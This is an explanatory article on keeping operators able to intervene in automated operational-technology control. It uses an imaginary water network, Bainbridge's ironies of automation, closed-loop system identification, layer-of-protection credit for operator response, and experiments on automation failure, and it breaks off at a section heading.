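# Human oversight of automated control in operational technology: keeping the knowledge and the ability to intervene

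## Automated control and what an operator needs in order to step in

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that detects or causes changes in the physical world, either directly or by managing other equipment, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Power grids, water systems, telecom networks and chemical plants depend on it to monitor or control equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and valves. A fault in OT can therefore have physical effects, such as a tank overflowing or a street losing power.

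Most of this equipment runs for long periods without a person touching it. Operators supervise it, usually from a control room, by watching screens and alarms, and they step in when something goes wrong. An intervention is any act by an operator that stops, overrides, corrects or replaces an automated decision. Operating companies rely on intervention in situations that the automation's designers did not foresee. But an operator who seldom controls the equipment by hand gets little practice and may be poorly prepared when the automation fails. Researchers have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s, mostly in automation without AI.

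### From the pump to the control room

In an imaginary small water network with an ordinary layout, a pump at a treatment works lifts water to a reservoir on a hill, and the water runs down to a town by gravity. A second pump is a spare. The reservoir holds 2,400 cubic metres and the town draws about 200 cubic metres an hour, so a full reservoir lasts about twelve hours with the pumps off. One pump delivers 500 cubic metres an hour.

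The field devices are at the bottom of the chain. A sensor measures the water level, and an actuator (here the motor starter) switches the pump. A local controller sits between them, typically a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. It compares the measured level with two set points, starting the pump when the level falls to 60% and stopping it at 90%. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop, and according to NIST such loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

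A supervisory system sits above the local controllers. Networks that cover a wide area generally use a type called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from each site every few seconds or minutes, stores them and raises alarms. Operators see the readings and alarms on a screen in the control room and can send new set points or commands back to the controllers. Some plants also have a safety system, often separate from the ordinary controls, that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. AI can be used at several of these levels, from small predictive models inside local controllers to advice on the operator's screen, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners.

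An operator in a distant control room sees the reservoir only through this chain. If the level sensor is wrong, both the controller and the operator will usually be wrong too.

### How much the software does on its own

NIST distinguishes three ways of running such a system. In manual mode, people control everything. In open-loop control, the equipment follows fixed settings. For example, a timer runs the pump from midnight to five regardless of the level. In closed-loop control, software measures the result of its own actions and adjusts them without a person approving each step. The rule that starts the pump at 60% and stops it at 90% is closed-loop control, and it doesn't require AI.

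Suppose the company now adds software that forecasts demand and electricity prices and works out when to pump. The software could give the operator a plan to read and decide whether to follow. It could show the plan on the screen and carry it out after a fifteen-minute veto period unless someone cancels it. Or it could send set points straight to the controller and revise them all day in a closed loop. These arrangements differ most when the operator is busy with something else. Unread advice has no effect on the pump, but a plan with a veto period goes ahead even if nobody reads it, and closed-loop changes take effect without a review step.

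In practice, advice can become automatic control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when a person accepts recommendations mainly because a computer produced them, the decision is in effect automatic. Its examples come from policing, welfare and medicine, but an operator who has approved a hundred sensible pumping plans in a row is in much the same position, and will probably check the next one less carefully than the first.

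A finer description comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- gathering information (the sensor replaces a worker reading a gauge)
- analysing it (software predicts that the level will reach 40% by six in the morning)
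- choosing an action (software settles on starting the pump at two)
- carrying the action out (the controller opens the valve and starts the motor in the right order)

The company could leave the choice to the operator and automate the first two stages heavily, or it could automate only the starting sequence. The degree of automation must therefore be described separately for each of the four stages, not as a single level for the whole network. Which stages are automated matters because experiments suggest that failures do more harm once automation chooses actions. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing part of it.

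The model describes the division of work better than it describes operators. In a reply to the human factors researcher Kaber, who had critiqued their work, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not match how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are safer to use as a vocabulary than as a source of predictions.

### Six conditions for an intervention

If the level sensor sticks at 85% while the pump is off, the controller keeps receiving 85%, which is above the level that starts the pump, so it leaves the pump off. The control room also shows 85%, and no alarm sounds. The reservoir holds 2,040 cubic metres when the sensor sticks and loses 200 every hour, so it will be empty in a little over ten hours. Whether an operator can prevent this depends on six conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

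The operator must first see the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three preconditions: the information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Here the true level is not available. The flow meters give an indirect clue, because they show 200 cubic metres an hour leaving and nothing arriving. The level should therefore fall by about eight percentage points an hour, and a flat line on the screen is the only sign that it isn't being measured.

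An operator who notices the flat line still has to judge whether the level sensor or the flow meter is at fault. That takes a mental model, an inner picture of cause and effect in the network, which explanations generated by the software may not supply. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily read explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The size of the effect may be different in a control room, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that an on-screen explanation can replace knowledge of the system.

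Operators can lack the authority to override a system in practice even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the formal right to override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A water company could similarly deter operators from overriding automated pump control by questioning everyone who pumps at peak electricity prices.

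The controls have to work and fit the problem. A stop button, the usual example of human control over a machine, is useless here because the pump has already stopped. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a wider range of interventions. A person may pause the automation, take over fine control for a while, or temporarily change the data or thresholds it uses. A person may also intervene to learn. For example, an operator who gets an automatic warning that a pump is failing can keep it running, with a spare at hand, to find out how good such warnings are.

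Herrmann wants interventions to expire by themselves, so that the automation resumes even if somebody forgets to switch it back on. This is sensible for most purposes but dangerous when a sensor is stuck. If the level reading were stuck at 85%, a controller that took over a running pump would never receive the 90% reading at which it stops the pump, and the reservoir would overflow.

Slow detection and a broken control both use up the time an operator has to step in. Suppose the operator spots the fault after eight hours, when the reservoir holds 440 cubic metres, enough for two hours and twelve minutes. If the remote start command fails and a technician needs ninety minutes to reach the works and start the pump by hand, the town keeps its water. If the operator spots the fault an hour later, only seventy-two minutes of water remain, and the same response comes too late.

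Finally, stepping in takes practised skill. Someone has to start the pump locally, opening its outlet valve gradually so that a pressure surge doesn't damage the main. Under manual control, the operator must also decide when to stop the pump, which the controller used to do. With no level reading, they have to work this out with a clock and a calculator. With 500 cubic metres an hour coming in and 200 going out, a reservoir with 440 cubic metres left in it will be full after about six and a half hours.

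### How the conditions fit the literature on overseeing AI

Research on human oversight of AI has reached a similar list from a different starting point. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet four requirements. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it. They also need self-control, which is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, and fitting intentions, which means that they want to reduce the risk. The paper argues that the first three amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

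Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An expensive option still counts if it works, such as sending a technician out at night to get the pump running.

Gaube and colleagues build on this work and divide the preconditions for intervening into oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability covers the person's authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation, and coordination with colleagues. Intervention feasibility covers whether an action is available, whether it would address the risk, and how much effort, money and time it would take. The six conditions map onto both schemes roughly as follows.

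| Condition | A failure in the water network | Requirement in Sterz and colleagues | Place in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the problem | The screen stays at 85% | Epistemic access | Monitoring |
| Understands it | The operator blames the flow meter | Epistemic access | Monitoring and capability |
| Has authority | A manager forbids pumping at peak prices | Causal power | Capability |
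| Has working controls | The remote start command fails | Causal power | Feasibility |
| Has enough time | The water runs out before the technician arrives | Causal power, epistemic access | Feasibility |
| Has the practised skill | The technician opens the valve too fast | No separate requirement | Capability |

It is useful to distinguish capability from feasibility because they need different remedies. An operator who has forgotten the starting sequence needs training, but if the start command never reaches the pump, the company may need a new radio link. A company that wants to know whether its staff can intervene has to test both capability and feasibility.

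Practised skill fits the older scheme least well. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave out competence. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the other requirements already cover most of what competence contributes. That works as a definition, but in OT there is still a good reason to list skill separately, because it can fade while everything else on the list looks sound. An operator may still have the job title, the password and the written procedure but now need an hour to complete the starting sequence, and nobody finds out until the operator has to step in.

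Authority is also hard to classify. Sterz and colleagues treat a situation in which the person's actions are ignored by default as a lack of causal power. The EDPS, restating their four requirements, replaces self-control with "agency", which includes the freedom to override without fear of the consequences. The original self-control requirement is narrower and more physical, covering overseers who are exhausted or whose work is so dull that their minds wander.

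The table has no row for self-control in that sense or for fitting intentions, because the six conditions assume an operator who is awake and willing, and neither is safe to assume. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Having no real say may also change how overseers see their role. In an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study measured what people felt, so it leaves open whether they would also have performed worse.

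How fully each requirement must be met depends on the stakes. Sterz and colleagues consider a person effective if they are effective enough for the context, and the EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for more formal and more fail-safe oversight where the risk is higher. Neither gives a threshold. These frameworks rest on argument and on findings from other fields, and they are more useful for deciding what to check in a control room than for predicting how often operators will succeed.

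Gaube and colleagues rank three uses of oversight from least to most demanding: taking over from a failed system, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the system could alone. That order makes sense for a radiologist, who reads scans every day anyway, but a water or power company might disagree with it. In a plant that nobody has run by hand for five years, taking over could well be the hardest of the three.

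### Personal skill and institutional knowledge

The six conditions describe one person at one moment. That person also relies on institutional knowledge, which is the knowledge held in an organisation's people, procedures, models and records about how its system behaves and why it was built that way. The definition in Sterz and colleagues applies to individuals, and they note that it would need adapting for groups. Gaube and colleagues come closer to covering institutional knowledge because they separate real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which engineers follow a system over days or weeks and redesign it where necessary. Much institutional knowledge comes from systemic oversight.

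Operators can lose the skill to intervene even when their company keeps the knowledge. Suppose the water company has drawings of the works, a hydraulic model of the mains, and a clear procedure for starting a pump by hand, but the automation has been so reliable that nobody on the current shifts has used the procedure. On the night of the stuck sensor, the technician reads it line by line, can't find the valve it names, and phones a colleague. The pump starts forty minutes too late, even though the company had all the information needed to start it on time.

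Operators can also keep the skill of manual control but lose the knowledge behind it, and this loss is harder to notice. In this version, the staff practise manual starts every month and are quick at them. Years ago, an engineer programmed the controller never to run both pumps at once, because the higher pressure had burst the old main below the works. The engineer has retired and nobody wrote the reason down. The limit exists only in the controller's code, so it doesn't apply under manual control. When the reservoir runs low, the operators switch to manual and start both pumps to refill it faster, and the main bursts again. More practice at starting pumps would not have prevented this, because the operators didn't know why the controller never ran both pumps at once.

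## Theory: why automation erodes the knowledge it relies on

Both of these failures followed years in which the automation worked well. *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic explanation of how good automation leaves people unprepared. It deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own, but she supports several steps of her argument with earlier studies.

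### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge notes that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In the water network, a programmer can easily write a rule that starts a pump when the level is low, but not one that copes with every combination of stuck sensors, burst mains and closed valves, so the operator has to handle the rare, hard cases.

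Automation leaves operators with the hard cases, which call for skills they used to maintain by handling the easy ones. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators changing a plant's output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the target, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around it. The sense of how far to turn a control, and when, fades without use, and later experiments have measured how fast. An expert who has spent years watching screens may therefore control the plant like a novice when taking over. If the plant then responds oddly, this operator will find it hard to tell a fault in the plant from a mistake in their last adjustment. And because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than ordinary manual control demands.

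Knowledge of cause and effect fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace this experience. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a company could automate a plant, see no ill effects for twenty years, and discover the problem only when the last people who had run it by hand retired.

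Even a well-trained operator is at a disadvantage when suddenly taking over. People who run a plant by hand have a mental picture of its current state, and Bainbridge notes that some came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who has only been supervising lacks that picture and at first has to act on very little information.

Watching the automation doesn't keep operators prepared either. Research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder if the company installed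 it because it can process more factors more quickly than a person can. Bainbridge thought the operator could then judge only whether the decisions looked acceptable. Checking is probably harder still with a neural network, because an engineer could at least read the rules in an older control program.

Automating most disturbances leaves operators with little practice at handling the rest. For example, if a plant has ten disturbances a year that need an operator, spread evenly over five crews, each crew handles two a year. If better automation deals with eight of the ten, each crew handles one every two and a half years. If the disturbances come at random times, the chance that a crew sees none in a given year rises from about 14% to about 67%. If the remaining disturbances come in four equally common kinds, a crew meets each kind about once a decade. The remaining disturbances are also likely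 to be the harder ones, because designers automate what they understand.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was unrealistic. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses to faults. Some operators may seek out practice themselves. She knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

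### How feedback hides a system's behaviour

Operators cannot fully make up for lack of practice by watching the system, because a good controller removes much of the behavior they could learn from.

Take a tank with a heater and a controller that holds the temperature near a target. Let y be the number of degrees above the target. Let u be the heater setting relative to normal, in steps, so that a negative u means less heat. Each step of heating warms the tank by two degrees. Let d be the disturbance, meaning the number of degrees by which other causes, such as hot weather or a warmer inflow, would heat the tank if nobody touched the heater. Once everything has settled:

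y = 2u + d

The controller turns the heater down by five steps for every degree above the target:

u = −5y

Putting the second equation into the first gives y = −10y + d, so 11y = d and y = d/11. The controller has reduced the effect of the disturbance to an eleventh. A disturbance that would otherwise raise the temperature by 11 degrees raises it by only one, which an operator could easily overlook.

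Now suppose that the heater is completely off at five steps below normal, so u cannot go below −5.

| Disturbance (d) | Heater setting (u) | Degrees above target (y) | Degrees above target with the heater left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 11 | −5 | 1 | 11 |
| 12 | −5 | 2 | 12 |
| 15 | −5 | 5 | 15 |

Up to a disturbance of 11 degrees, the temperature hardly moves. Beyond that, the controller cannot turn its output down any further, and each additional degree of disturbance warms the tank by one degree. When the disturbance grows from 11 to 15 degrees, an increase of about a third, the temperature error rises from one degree to five. This looks like a sudden failure to the operator, although the cause may have been building up for weeks.

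Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way by counteracting it, so that trends become visible only when they are beyond control. Accident investigators have found real cases. Her remedy was to have the automation also monitor for unusual movements. In the tank, the heater setting falls steadily to its limit while the temperature stays almost flat, so a screen that shows only the temperature leaves out the one reading that would have given a warning.

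The records are also misleading about the effect of heating. Every pair of values that the controller logs before it reaches its limit fits the line y = −0.2u, which is the controller's own rule rearranged. Anyone who took that line for the tank's behaviour would conclude that each step of heating cools the tank by 0.2 degrees, when each step actually warms it by two degrees. Collecting more of these readings doesn't help, because they would all lie on the same line.

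An operator who went by the logged pattern would turn the heater up when taking back manual control of an overheating tank, and software trained on the same logs could do the same. Nobody would actually make this mistake with a heater, because everyone knows what a heater does, but the effect of a valve in a large chemical plant or a setting in a telecom network is often much less obvious.

Other controllers produce other misleading patterns. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its output until the error disappears. The correlation between the controller's output and the variable it controlled was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, although the output directly caused changes in the variable. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which had no direct connection, was −0.999. In the tank example, an analyst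 would find the heater's output almost perfectly correlated with the weather and uncorrelated with the temperature. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that a cause is correlated with its effect, and Kennaway argues that they cannot work on such systems.

### What engineers learned from modelling systems under control

Engineers in system identification, which builds mathematical models from measurements, met this problem decades ago. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) surveyed the early work and showed that methods based on correlations can return the inverse of the controller instead of a model of the plant. The −0.2 in the tank example is such an inverse.

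They also showed that methods which respect the order of cause and effect can fail. Suppose that a different tank keeps 90% of its temperature error from one minute to the next, and that each step of heating adds 0.2 degrees:

next y = 0.9y + 0.2u

With the controller u = −2y, the error halves every minute. It would also halve in a tank that kept 50% of its error and whose heater did nothing, or in one that kept 30% and whose heater cooled it by 0.1 degrees per step. All three tanks would produce identical logs, because the logs show only how fast the error shrinks. The engineer needs to know both how much error the tank keeps and how much the heater changes its temperature per step, and can't work these out from the logs even knowing the controller's rule.

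An engineer who has a reliable figure of 90% for the tank from the original design can work out the heater's effect from the logs. Operating companies therefore have a reason to keep design records, since logs from normal running may not be able to replace them.

Logs from normal operation are sometimes useful, though. Enqvist's Linköping University lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* explains that one standard method gives correct results if the data vary enough and the model can describe both the system and its disturbances. Routine target changes may supply that variation. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) proved in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that, for one common class of models, a sufficiently complex controller or a long enough delay can make the data informative without any test. According to Linköping University's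 *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), production plants and water systems usually collect measurements around the clock but do not always build models from them, because of the difficulties that feedback causes.

The general remedy is to make deliberate test changes. In the first tank, suppose an engineer adds 11 steps to the controller's command while the disturbance stays constant. As the tank warms, the controller removes ten of them. The heater ends up one step higher and the temperature two degrees higher, which gives the correct effect of +2 degrees per step. If the disturbance keeps varying, the engineer can repeat the test many times and look only at the movements that follow the test signal. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in this way to remove the bias that feedback causes.

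Switching between controllers can also work. If the second tank runs for a while with u = −3y, its error shrinks each minute to 30% of its previous value instead of 50%. In the imaginary tank with the useless heater, the rate would not change. Gustavsson and colleagues found that two suitably different controllers are enough for a system with as many inputs as outputs.

Tests have drawbacks, and people don't always accept the results, as happened at an Australian sugar mill in the mid-1990s. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, describes a machine in which cane fell down a chute, past an adjustable flap, and into heavy rollers. One controller changed the rollers' speed to regulate the height of the cane in the chute. Another moved the flap to regulate the torque, or turning force, on the rollers. This arrangement made physical sense and had worked adequately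 for many years.

When a team tried to improve it, they added test signals of 30% of the speed's full range and 20% of the flap's, because smaller ones would have been lost among the natural variations in the cane. The resulting models kept showing that the flap had almost no effect on the torque. To convince the engineers, the team switched off the feedback and partly closed the flap. They had about eight minutes before the chute was nearly full. The height of the cane rose steadily, but the torque didn't noticeably respond.

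The old controllers had emptied the chute indirectly. When it filled up, one controller sped up the rollers, which lowered the torque. The lower torque led the other controller to open the flap, which let the cane out. Bitmead writes that not everyone was easily convinced, even after the test. This is one case and it concerns engineers more than operators, but it shows that a wrong mental model can survive for years while the automation performs well enough that nobody has to test the model.

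Engineers can limit the disruption. Hu and colleagues developed a method that chooses test signals whose effect on the output stays within limits set by the user, although they tried it only in numerical experiments. In mobile networks, regular testing is already part of normal service. Bitmead notes that every data packet includes a sequence that carries no information for the user but lets the equipment keep adapting, and that this seriously reduces capacity.

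AI doesn't remove the need for such tests. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) found that feedback biases neural-network models too. Their method for correcting this still requires an injected test signal and a known controller. A company that trains a model on ordinary logs, perhaps to preserve what retiring staff know, could therefore get one that predicts well while the automation is running but fails when the automation is off and an operator most needs the model. An operator who moves the controls is also running a small test, which is a benefit of Bainbridge's spell of hands-on control in every shift that she didn't discuss.

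### The case for removing the human backup

If people make such poor backups, an operating company could reasonably spend its money on reducing its need for them. Bainbridge's own evidence on vigilance supports this view. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a 2013 conference paper, contrasts operators with devices such as relief valves, which open by themselves when the pressure gets too high. An operator's response is manual, so it is subject to human error, and it also varies with working conditions. *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010), from the safety consultancy Process Improvement Institute, warns that error rates during a plant restart can rise by a factor of ten or twenty if staff are exhausted from weeks of overtime.

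Bainbridge accepted part of this case. She wanted the plant to shut down automatically where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

A short formula makes the choice clearer:

expected loss per year = events per year × (1 − recovery rate) × loss per event

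An event here is a disturbance that the automation can't handle, and the recovery rate is the share of events in which the operator prevents the loss. Suppose a plant has ten events a year and its well-practised operators recover from 95% of them. It suffers 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 losses a year. Better automation then cuts the events to two, but the operators, now out of practice, recover from only 70%, so losses rise slightly to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 a year. The new automation is safer only if the recovery rate stays above 75%, the rate at which losses would still be 0.5 a year.

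The recovery rate needed to break even falls quickly as the automation improves. With one event a year, the operators need to recover from only half of the events. With one event every two years, the plant suffers no more than its original 0.5 losses a year even if the operators never recover from one. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the recovery rate to fall as events become rarer, but she doesn't show that it falls fast enough to cancel the benefit. On these numbers, a company that can make failures rare enough doesn't need to keep its operators in practice.

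This conclusion could be wrong because the formula treats every loss as equally bad, whereas the events that remain may be the worst ones. If each loss is one and a half times as bad as before, the break-even rate with two events a year rises from 75% to about 83%. The conclusion could also be wrong if the extra automation shares a weakness with the automation it is supposed to back up. In the water network, a second controller that read the same stuck level sensor would add no protection.

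A designer can also remove only the failures that somebody has foreseen. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes its title from Bainbridge, argues more broadly that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, when it is an asset without which few of their usual solutions would work. Bainbridge likewise pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so companies rely on operators to fill the gaps. Failures that nobody has listed are the main reason for having a human backup, but the formula has no term for them.

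Training may be more necessary when events are rare, as Bainbridge argued, but according to the formula it also prevents fewer losses. Raising the recovery rate from 70% to 80% prevents one loss every five years if there are two events a year, but only one loss a century if there is one event a decade. The case for paying to preserve a rarely used skill is therefore strongest where a single loss would be severe and the system has no cheap, safe way to stop. A chemical plant can often shut down a reactor and lose a day's production. A water or power company is less able to do this, because stopping the supply is itself the loss it wants to avoid.

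### How safety analysis credits an operator's response

When process-safety engineers decide how many safeguards a plant needs, they have to estimate how likely its operators are to intervene successfully. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and multiply this by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year with no safeguards. If operators respond successfully to nine out of ten high-level alarms, it overflows once in ten years. If an automatic shut-off then works 99 times out of 100, it overflows once in a thousand years.

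British guidance limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an ordinary alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which the UK safety regulator HSE last updated in December 2020, sets the limit at a factor of 10, meaning that the alarm and response together are assumed to fail at least one time in ten. A company that wants to claim more must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system under the standard BS EN 61511, which does allow an operator to be part of such a system.

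The factor applies to the whole chain, from the sensor and alarm to the operator and the valve. If the equipment works 95% of the time, the operator must also succeed about 95% of the time for the chain to work 90% of the time. HSE sets no figure for operator reliability and warns that methods for estimating it require expert users and are open to error.

Practice outside the guidance varies. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others allowed a factor of up to 100. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, accepts a human response as a safeguard in its 2001 and 2015 books on LOPA. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* reports that LOPA allows one such response per scenario, and that many organisations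 are prejudiced against using any.

Credit also depends on time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a 2010 conference paper, describes a method in which the safety team works out how long a successful response may take, and how much of that time the operator needs to decide and to act. Figures in minutes are harder to find in the standards. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article on a trade website, gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes when the operator can act from the control room, and considerably longer when someone has to go out to the equipment. Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee credit. In a worked example about switching between storage tanks, Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) treats the operator's response as only a possible safeguard, if the operator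 is quick enough, even though more than 60 minutes are available.

Under these rules, the water company in the earlier example could claim very little credit. The stuck sensor triggered no alarm, so the operator had nothing to respond to. An alarm based on the same sensor would not have counted either. Similarly, one level alarm in the tank-switching example does not count because it is not independent of the cause of the problem. If only seventy-two minutes of water remain when a technician needs ninety, the response earns no credit, however skilled the technician is.

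The weakness of this approach is that the credit can stay the same while the skill declines. In the expected-loss example, the 95% recovery rate gives a risk reduction factor of 20, and the 70% rate gives just over 3. An analyst who gave both crews the usual factor of 10 would underestimate the 70% crew's failure rate by a factor of three. Process Improvement Institute tells sites to keep the conditions behind their error figures, such as fatigue, consistently controlled over the long term. Practice is another such condition, and every improvement in the automation reduces it.

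### Why theory cannot supply the recovery rates

The recovery rates of 95% and 70% are invented, and other rates can reverse the result of the comparison. Theory gives reasons to expect a decline but doesn't predict its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize models that rank automation by level, doubt that researchers will ever have enough data to predict such rates for a new design. They quote a 1985 verdict on this kind of data, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," and considered it still correct more than thirty years later.

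An operating company can't easily measure the rate from its own records either, because good automation leaves few events to count. A plant with two events a year has twenty in a decade. If its operators recovered from fourteen of them, the observed rate would be 70%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%. The break-even rate of 75% lies well inside that range, so after ten years the company still wouldn't know whether the new automation had made the plant safer. Staff and software would also have changed by then, so the early events would no longer represent the current plant. Simulators can produce far more events, but operators using them usually know that something is about to go wrong.

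## Experiments on operators when automation fails

Real failures are rare, so experimenters make automation fail on purpose. Usually, people run a simulated system with automation that works well for a while and then stops or makes a mistake. The experimenters vary how much of the work is automated and compare how well people cope with the failure.

Experimenters usually measure routine performance, which is how well the operator and the automation do together while everything works. They also measure performance on the return to manual control, when the operator must do by hand what the automation was doing. Many measure situation awareness too, which is the operator's grasp of the system's present state, what that state means and what will happen next. One common method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. In the imaginary water network, the questions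 might be how full the reservoir is, whether the pump is running and when the level will next reach 60%.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used this approach with a navigation task and an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' rules. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive thinking, because people take in less when they receive decisions than when they make them. This loss of awareness can appear within a single session, whereas Bainbridge was mainly concerned with skills that fade over years.

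The later *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) looked at the parts of the task separately. Thirty people shared a simulated control task with a computer in various ways. While everything worked, they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and raised situation awareness but hardly improved performance. More automation therefore doesn't always reduce awareness, and its effects depend on which part of the work the computer takes over.

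### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, in which three of them and a fourth researcher tested the hypothesis. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

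| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. The analyst takes every pair of conditions in an experiment and checks whether the one with more automation had the better performance. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs where it did minus the number where it did not, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse.

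The meta-analysis counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ significantly. Performance is worse with more automation in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied. With the standard correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.816. Several experiments in the published results have a tau of 0.816 or −0.816. If an experiment has only two conditions, tau can only be +1, 0 or −1.

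Tau therefore measures how consistently performance changes with automation, not how large the change is. An experiment where people were two seconds slower can produce the same tau as one where they were two minutes slower. The figure of −0.337 doesn't mean that operators did a third worse, and it can't be converted into the recovery rates used in the expected-loss formula.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured the return to manual control. The correlation was negative in five, at or near zero in three, and positive in one. The p-value of 0.031 is for a one-sided test, which can detect only the predicted harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that automation helps while it works is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm when it fails.

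The best-known finding of the meta-analysis is that the harm begins when automation chooses actions as well as gathering or analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance on return to manual control was −0.90, far stronger than in the whole set. The researchers attributed this to operators keeping better track of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They advised designers who are seriously concerned about the return to manual control to leave people some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which extra automation brought benefits without costs.

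This boundary rests on less evidence than the figure suggests. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured the return to manual control, with correlations of −0.816 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The 1999 experiment also found a somewhat different boundary, since people recovered worse when they stopped carrying out actions. An operating company can reasonably check its operators' performance when it automates choices, but it would be rash to assume that all lower levels of automation are safe.

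### The trade-off in a simulated process plant

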